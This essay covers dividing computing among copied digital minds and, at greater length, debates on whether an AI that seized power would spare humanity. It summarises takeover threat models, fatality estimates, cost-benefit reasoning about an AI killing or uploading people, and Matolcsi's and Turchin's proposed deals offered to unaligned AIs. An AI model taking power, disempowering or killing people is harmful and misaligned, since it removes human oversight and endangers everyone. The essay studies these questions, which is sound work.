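The most natural promise is a fixed allowance per person, which the upkeep calculation assumes. Each mind gets enough computing for itself and its world, whatever anyone else does. The computing the host must supply then grows in proportion to the population, but the people who decide how many copies to make don't have to supply it. After the population has doubled 47 times, the host would have to break its promise or give up all other uses of its computers.

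Shulman and Bostrom consider a government that pays an equal basic income to humans and to rapidly multiplying digital minds. As the population grows, the payment has to shrink until it is too small to keep a biological human alive. If the government instead spends each dollar where it does the most good, the money goes to the minds that are cheapest to run, because the same sum might give one of them a year of life and a human only a day. Emulated people would get priority over biological humans once computers were efficient enough to make them cheaper to support, but they would lose out to AIs designed to live well on far less computing.

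If humanity's share is fixed, the host knows from the start how much it will give up. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that benefit far more from each unit of resources, and giving 99.99 percent to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. They argue that the third option is almost as good as the best alternative from either side's point of view. On Bostrom's planet-mass computer, 0.01 percent would give each of eight billion people about 12 billion times the computing power they need to run in real time. If the population doubled every 25 years, it could double 33 times before anyone fell below that minimum, after about 840 years.

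But a shared pool rewards people for copying themselves, because someone who makes a thousand copies gets a thousand more portions and everyone else's portion shrinks. The host could prevent this by giving each person alive at the start an equal part of the pool, to be divided with any copies they make. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same approach for voting, with a person and their copies sharing one vote. People who never copied themselves would keep their full portion forever, but later copies in a large family could be born with too little to live on through no choice of their own. Running them more slowly would reduce their cost, though not below the cost of storing them, and the host would have to decide whether that was an acceptable way to treat them.

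Limits on copying deal with the cause directly. Shulman and Bostrom ask what a society would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think it would soon restrict reproduction, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt any welfare system. It could issue permits, or require parents to put up a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. For an emulated person who might live for millions of years, hardware and a power source would be a safer bond than money, because investments can't keep growing once the supply of resources stops growing.

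| Rule | Cost to the host | Effect on someone who makes no copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance for every person, copies included | Grows with the population, without limit | None until the host runs out |
| Fixed share for humanity, split equally among everyone alive | Fixed fraction | Their portion shrinks as others copy |
| Fixed share, split among the original people and their copies | Fixed fraction | None |
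| Fixed allowance with a cap on copying | Fixed amount, so a falling fraction as the host grows | None |

The cap uses the least of the host's resources, and it is the only one of these rules that keeps the share as small as the calculations suggest. It also interferes most with people's lives. Hanson preferred a tax on copies to a ban, partly because people might make illegal copies in secret. He noted that, awkwardly, the copies would be poorer than the people who received the tax proceeds. Secret copying would be harder if the host owned all the computers, since every extra person takes up petabytes of memory.

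Any of these rules would have to last far longer than any human institution has. Shulman and Bostrom think making them last is harder than describing a fair division, because the people the rules protect would soon be outnumbered by minds that think much faster. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to keep the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They are less sure whether it is right to build someone's preferences so precisely that their consent is guaranteed.

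## Whether a negligible cost would be paid

Every rule for sharing out a supply of computing assumes that the host wants to keep people alive. An AI that seized power from its makers might not want to, and writers disagree about how much it would then matter that keeping people alive takes only a small share of the supply.

### A trillionth of concern

Soares argues in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI wholly indifferent to people would destroy them. Christiano made the case for survival in a comment on the essay. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI at most a billionth more resources, in which case almost any preference about people, for or against, would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters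 well or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

The argument works only if the AI cares at least slightly about humans. Christiano points out that humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth must expect it to be a million times less kind than humans. Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy. An AI with many loosely related wishes is more likely to have one about the people who built it, and training does little to remove a wish that takes so few resources to satisfy.

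In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a string of accidents, and that an AI has a different history. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if so many separate things can make a mind kind, other minds will probably have some of their own, and that AI developers reward their systems for treating people well. He takes more seriously the objection that evolution stopped shaping humans before they were clever enough to drop kindness wherever it didn't benefit them, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But continued training would remove kindness only if being kind made the AI do worse in training.

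One species is weak evidence for either side, so Christiano's conclusion is modest. He could accept an estimate of 50 percent for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not 10 percent.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training might give AIs a slight concern for humanity. Developers first train language models on human writing and then try to align them with their makers' intentions. Even if alignment mostly fails, these two steps might leave an AI with as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would save the octopuses from dying out if doing so took few resources and carried no risk. The AIs' concern could fade, however, unless their values stayed stable through all their successors.

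In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that they have a motive and it is enough. After adding the other ways people could die, he puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at around 25 percent and expects about half of all people to be killed. One reader who found his reasoning sensible still put the chance that an AI would care even a little at only 10 to 15 percent, and nobody has data that would settle the difference.

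### Why a small cost still needs a reason

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, who has a luxury-goods fortune of $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he has no particular reason to, and being rich doesn't give him one.

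If Anyone Builds It gives the same reply with more ordinary examples. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would be a negligible expense, but hardly anyone does it. Few people give the nearest anthill enough sugar to keep the ants well fed. An AI would use 800 gigawatts to feed people only if it preferred that to every other use of the power. Indiscriminate generosity wouldn't help much either. Arnault's fortune would pay for about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, but there are vastly more things than that to spend $77 on.

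People might hope to earn their keep by trading. The law of comparative advantage, a theorem in economics, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each ends up with the same amount of food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

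The theorem of comparative advantage compares two countries trading with the same countries leaving each other alone, but a much stronger country can also take the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the hay they ate. To keep its sunlight through trade, humanity would have to use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with the same sunlight.

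An AI with modest ambitions might leave plenty of sunlight unused. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such a system, because a more driven one would earn them more money. He also argues that if training gives an AI a hundred strange goals, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always do slightly better with a little more energy. This resembles Christiano's argument about messy preferences. If both are right, the same AI would have a slight wish to keep people and an unlimited desire for the sunlight they use, and its behaviour would depend on how it weighed the two.

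### Horses, ants and endangered species

The Arnault comparison is unfair in one respect. If Arnault gave $77 to everyone who wanted it, he could spend over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, so he needs a policy of refusing. Humanity is a single claimant, and a fairly conspicuous one to an AI that people built. Rich people also pay for things that catch their interest. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11 rocket engines raised from the seabed, but adds that whoever benefits from such a whim doesn't get to choose it. Yudkowsky offers the Arnault comparison only to rebut people who think the solar system's size is enough to keep the Earth safe.

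The anthill example fits better if the anthill is on a building site. Most people neither feed nor poison the ants in a forest, which would be reassuring if people needed only to be left alone by an AI to survive. But once collectors surround the Sun, the Earth goes dark unless somebody prevents it. Somebody would therefore have to go to some trouble to save people, as a builder would to save the ants.

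Soares's examples are larger animals. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of those left are alive because some people enjoy having them around. Cows survive in huge numbers partly because nobody can yet turn the same feed into something people like better. If cultured meat becomes good enough, their numbers may fall too. Christiano, by contrast, thinks people care slightly about what cows themselves want, and wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain.

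Endangered species give some support to both sides. People have driven many species to extinction, and critics of the optimistic view also cite the treatment of indigenous peoples. Yet humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income on conservation. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* attributes the extinctions to how burdensome it is to protect species that are hard to notice, hard to coordinate over, or damaging to live beside. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people benefit from using them, and a mature AI would have no such use for humans.

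That explanation is plausible, but it assumes that a competent AI would act on even its smallest priorities. Greenblatt points out that human organizations hardly ever do, because a tiny, unusual project takes more effort to arrange than it seems worth. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this. Protected animals in nature reserves also have no say in the terms of their protection. Managers decide how many animals there should be and sometimes shoot the surplus.

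### Concern aimed at something else

Soares's main objection to Christiano is that an AI could care slightly about many different things, most of which would not lead it to keep existing people alive and well. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. Similarly, an AI could easily spare a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive, but it may see a better use for that trillionth.

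*But why would the AI kill us?* applies this to conservation. People who set out to preserve the environment might, if they had the power, also redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI that treated humanity in the same spirit might keep an improved imitation of it. The AI could also go wrong by giving people exactly what they asked for, since perhaps only the most careful would avoid ruining themselves. It would also have to decide what to do about babies, who may have no wish to grow up.

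Christiano thinks this makes kindness look harder than it is. An ordinary person who tries to help a creature and sees that it plainly hates the help will try something else. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human interests to work out that people don't want to be killed, and if it is afraid of doing harm, it can leave them alone. Another participant doubted that an AI would keep any special regard for existing people if it reflected for long enough, since it might come to care just as much about the minds it could create in their place.

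Much depends on what kind of concern an AI has for humans. An AI that likes human-shaped things has reason to replace people with versions it likes better. One that thinks it wrong to interfere with creatures already living somewhere has reason to leave existing humans in peace, though not to create new ones. A commenter on Soares's essay expects the second kind, because AIs learn from human culture, where rules against interfering with others are widespread. During the exchange, Soares came to think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them.

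If a billionth of an AI's resources is enough to keep humanity alive, it is probably also enough to do something strange to everyone that people would hate. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to have active motives to kill people or to change them in ways as bad as death, and he puts the chance that such motives cause mass deaths at 8 percent.

### A fraction or an absolute amount

Christiano and Greenblatt measure the resources needed as a fraction of everything the AI could have. A commenter objected to Greenblatt that even a billionth of the reachable universe contains whole galaxies, which an AI could put to enormous use. In the commenter's example, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples.

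Two hypothetical AIs could each eventually reach about 2 × 10^21 stars, based on Ord's 20 billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars in each. Sparing people would delay each AI by a month, losing it one part in 60 billion of those stars. Both value keeping humanity alive exactly as much as going from one star to two. They differ only in how they value additional stars. The linear AI values every star equally, while the other has diminishing returns and gains the same amount of value each time its number of stars doubles.

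| | Linear | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Value of n stars | n | log2(n) |
| Value of keeping humanity alive | 1 | 1 |
| Value of 2 × 10^21 stars | 2 × 10^21 | 71 |
| Loss from a month's delay | 3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Choice | Kills everyone | Spares everyone |

The linear AI would spare people only if that delayed it by less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Running eight billion emulations on 2026 chips would take about 3 × 10^-10 of one star's output, and the AI values humanity as much as a whole star. So if it already had everyone's scans, it would keep the emulations running for as long as the star lasted, but it wouldn't wait for the scans to be made.

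A loss that is a tiny fraction of what an AI stands to gain can still outweigh the value it places on human lives. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star as a gain of 1,000, and suggested that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. Eight billion deaths would be a loss of 8 × 10^9, so the AI would certainly give up the Sun to prevent them. But it would lose about 3 × 10^13 from a month's delay. By these figures, it would kill everyone to avoid a delay of more than about ten minutes.

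Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. He uses "slight caring" to mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. An AI might behave this way if it divided its resources among its goals, as a government divides its budget among departments, or if it followed rules. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

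This reply makes the argument consistent, but it also requires a stronger premise. On Greenblatt's definition, an AI that "cares slightly" would give up billions of stars for people it has no use for, which is more than the phrase suggests. Humans do seem to have motives of that kind, at least at the scale of their own wealth, but no human has ever had to give up anything as large as a galaxy to act on them.

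### Offering the AI a deal

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them in the hope of a reward. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses the AI directly, giving about forty independent reasons to let humanity live and asking for a millionth of the AI's resources. For an AI that ruled the galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars.

Many of the reasons to keep people alive concern uncertainty. People carry information that the AI might need, perhaps to predict what aliens are like. It might also be able to sell people, or information about them, to an alien civilization. It can kill them later if they prove useless, but it can't easily bring them back. Turchin thinks even weak reasons like these would be enough, because the atoms and living space that people take up amount to less than 10^-11 of the AI's resources.

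Most of these reasons don't require keeping people alive, because a record of each person would be enough. An AI that wants information or something to sell could scan everyone and then use the Earth as it likes. Turchin's strongest argument for keeping people alive is that the AI may be in a simulation, a virtual world that someone built to test how it treats its makers. A young AI has the most to gain from killing people, since they could still switch it off, but it is also the easiest kind to simulate and the kind most worth testing. Turchin puts the chance that a message making this case would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 percent.

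Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this idea into a specific offer. Suppose that humanity succeeds in aligning its AI and spreads through the universe. It then simulates many civilizations that are about to build AI, and watches what happens when an AI takes over in one of them. If the AI leaves people free on Earth and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Otherwise it can expect at best a server to run on. An AI that has really taken over can't tell whether it is being tested. If q is its estimate of the chance that it is, and sparing people costs it one planet, it should cooperate when

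10q > 1 − q

which means whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

The plan works only if sparing people costs an AI very little, because the successful humans can't offer more than they own. Suppose humans win in a fraction p of possible histories and unaligned AIs win in the rest. If sparing people costs an AI a fraction c of its universe, the humans must offer at least c(1 − p)/p of theirs. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay costs an AI at most one hundred-millionth of its universe. If humans win only 1 percent of the time, they would then have to give about a millionth of their universe, which a few sentimental people might be willing to do. With the same odds, if sparing people cost 2 percent of a universe, the humans would have to give almost two universes.

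Soares doubts that there would be enough survivors to provide the resources. Both he and Matolcsi discuss the plan in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches that are all real. Soares suspects that by the time a civilization is about to fail, its fate is nearly fixed, and that fewer than one in 2^75 of the branches containing the same people survive. Even if those survivors offered everything they had, each doomed branch would get an average of about a twentieth of a star. Branches that split off much earlier would include more survivors, but they would have a huge number of lost civilizations to rescue and little reason to pick ours. There might also be rival bids, such as an AI offering two planets full of paperclips for one planet full of staples.

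Matolcsi replied that the world is more chaotic than that, and that over several years a war over Taiwan could halt chip production or some other accident could change the outcome. He added that if the odds were as lopsided as one in 2^75, nobody's work on AI safety, including Soares's, could make much difference. Soares answered that he doesn't know which way the outcome is fixed, and that this is reason enough to work on it.

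They made more progress when they began to negotiate a bet than they had by arguing. Soares withdrew his claim that simulators could not pick out the AIs that really exist, and accepted that some aliens might pay because of an agreement of this kind. He still thinks the simulation is unnecessary, because aliens could introduce themselves and buy the people for a star. What happened to the people would then depend on the buyers' tastes, and he expects it to be weird rather than nice.

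The offer also relies on a promise that nobody can enforce. Once humans are safe, they may see no reason to give planets to an AI in a simulation. Matolcsi compares the promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any fortune they make as an adult on action figures, and thinks most adults would keep it. A commenter replied that adults find this easy because extra money soon stops mattering to them, and that people who could turn every additional star into more happy lives would find the same fraction much harder to give up.

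The AI might also simply ignore arguments about simulations, a possibility that Matolcsi lists himself.

### Rivals and threats

Christiano expects that if people die after an AI takeover, the most likely cause will be conflict between AIs, in which a delay of even a few days could decide the outcome. Competing AIs might therefore cut any use of resources that doesn't help them grow. Hanson expected competition among uploads to have the same effect.

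If an AI devotes a fraction f of its income to people while its rivals grow by a factor of G, it ends up with G^(−f) times their resources. Growing from the power used by today's AI chips to all the starlight within reach is a factor of about 10^36. Over that growth, an AI that spent 1 percent of its income on people would finish with 44 percent of its rivals' resources. One that spent a billionth would finish less than a ten-millionth behind, which is too small a gap to matter in competition. The danger is mainly at the start, when people need a much larger share.

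Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people early. A species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person for about as much energy as the person's body uses. Uploads would be simpler to guard, because they could only build things on computers the AI controls.

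If one AI wins quickly, as Soares expects, competition ends and the outcome depends on that system's motives. Competition could also end with several AIs holding secure property. They would need rules for dividing resources among themselves, and a rule that let the strong rob the weak would threaten most of them. If the rules protected humans too, people who owned even a tiny share could live on it. But the AIs could agree to respect one another's property and leave humans out. European powers took other people's land even though they fought each other for centuries.

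Having many AIs also gives people more chances of finding one that cares. If each of a hundred AIs had an independent 5 percent chance of caring enough to spend resources on preserving humanity, the chance that at least one would is over 99 percent. But AIs trained on similar data would probably have similar motives, which would make that chance lower. Greenblatt points to the opposite risk, that with more rogue AIs, it is more likely that one will gain from a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Secure property rights would protect people from that only if they covered lives as well as possessions.

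### What kind of survival

An AI with a slight reason to spare people has an equally slight reason to use more resources on them than it must. The minimum that would satisfy it depends on its reason for sparing them.

| Why the AI spares people | Cheapest way to satisfy that reason |
|---|---|
| They hold information it might need | An archive of scans that it may never run |
| Aliens might buy them | The same archive, kept until a buyer appears |
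| Someone may be testing it | Whatever the testers would reward most |
| It likes having humanlike minds around | New minds that suit it better |
| It respects what existing people want | A life they would choose |

An archive is the easiest of these to imagine an indifferent AI keeping, since dense enough storage could fit eight billion minds in a car's fuel tank. Turchin asks any AI that feels it has to kill everyone to do it as late as possible and "in a reversible way", by freezing or scanning their brains. An AI could store even less by keeping only genetic data and the contents of the internet, which might let humanity continue but wouldn't save anyone now alive. The discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how an AI might restart humanity from these, with AIs pretending to be human for the first generation.

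Uploading people against their wishes would preserve more, though by Greenblatt's standard it could still count as death. Matolcsi offers an AI ten planets for leaving people physically alive and free, but only two for running them as uploads, and only if his advisers were sure that the uploads had experiences like those of the originals. This gives the AI a reason to keep bodies alive even though uploads take fewer resources.

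The extra resources that bodies need might not be decisive. Greenblatt guesses that once AIs are secure, keeping people physically alive would take at most about a thousand times the resources of uploading them. That estimate seems reasonable for people in shelters, since their food would contain about 350 times as much energy as uploads at the Landauer limit would use, but it is far too low if people keep the whole Earth and its sunlight. Christiano thinks the choice between bodies and uploads matters if an AI's concern for people is around a trillionth, but that at a billionth people wouldn't have to die.

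If the AI did respect people's wishes, they could have very good lives, with health, safety and interesting problems to solve. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that once a superintelligence has set aside a share of resources for humanity, it has no reason to manage that share badly, and that managing it well would take only a little more. But people could never become as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter than they would own. In the very distant future, a small share would also run out sooner than a large one.

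Soares doesn't rule out that uploaded humans would be kept running, perhaps on a spare asteroid turned into a computer. He considers this a small consolation for losing the rest of the universe. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so a writer who expects humans to survive this way shouldn't tell them that everyone will die.

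The outcome described in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is less fragile than one reader suggested, because keeping people alive would take so few resources. The reader called it a very fragile equilibrium, arguing that the AIs would let people die out if they valued them slightly less and would share real power if they valued them slightly more. But an AI that allocates resources in proportion to its concern could keep people alive with a billionth of what it has, and might have to care about them ten million times as much before it gave them even 1 percent.
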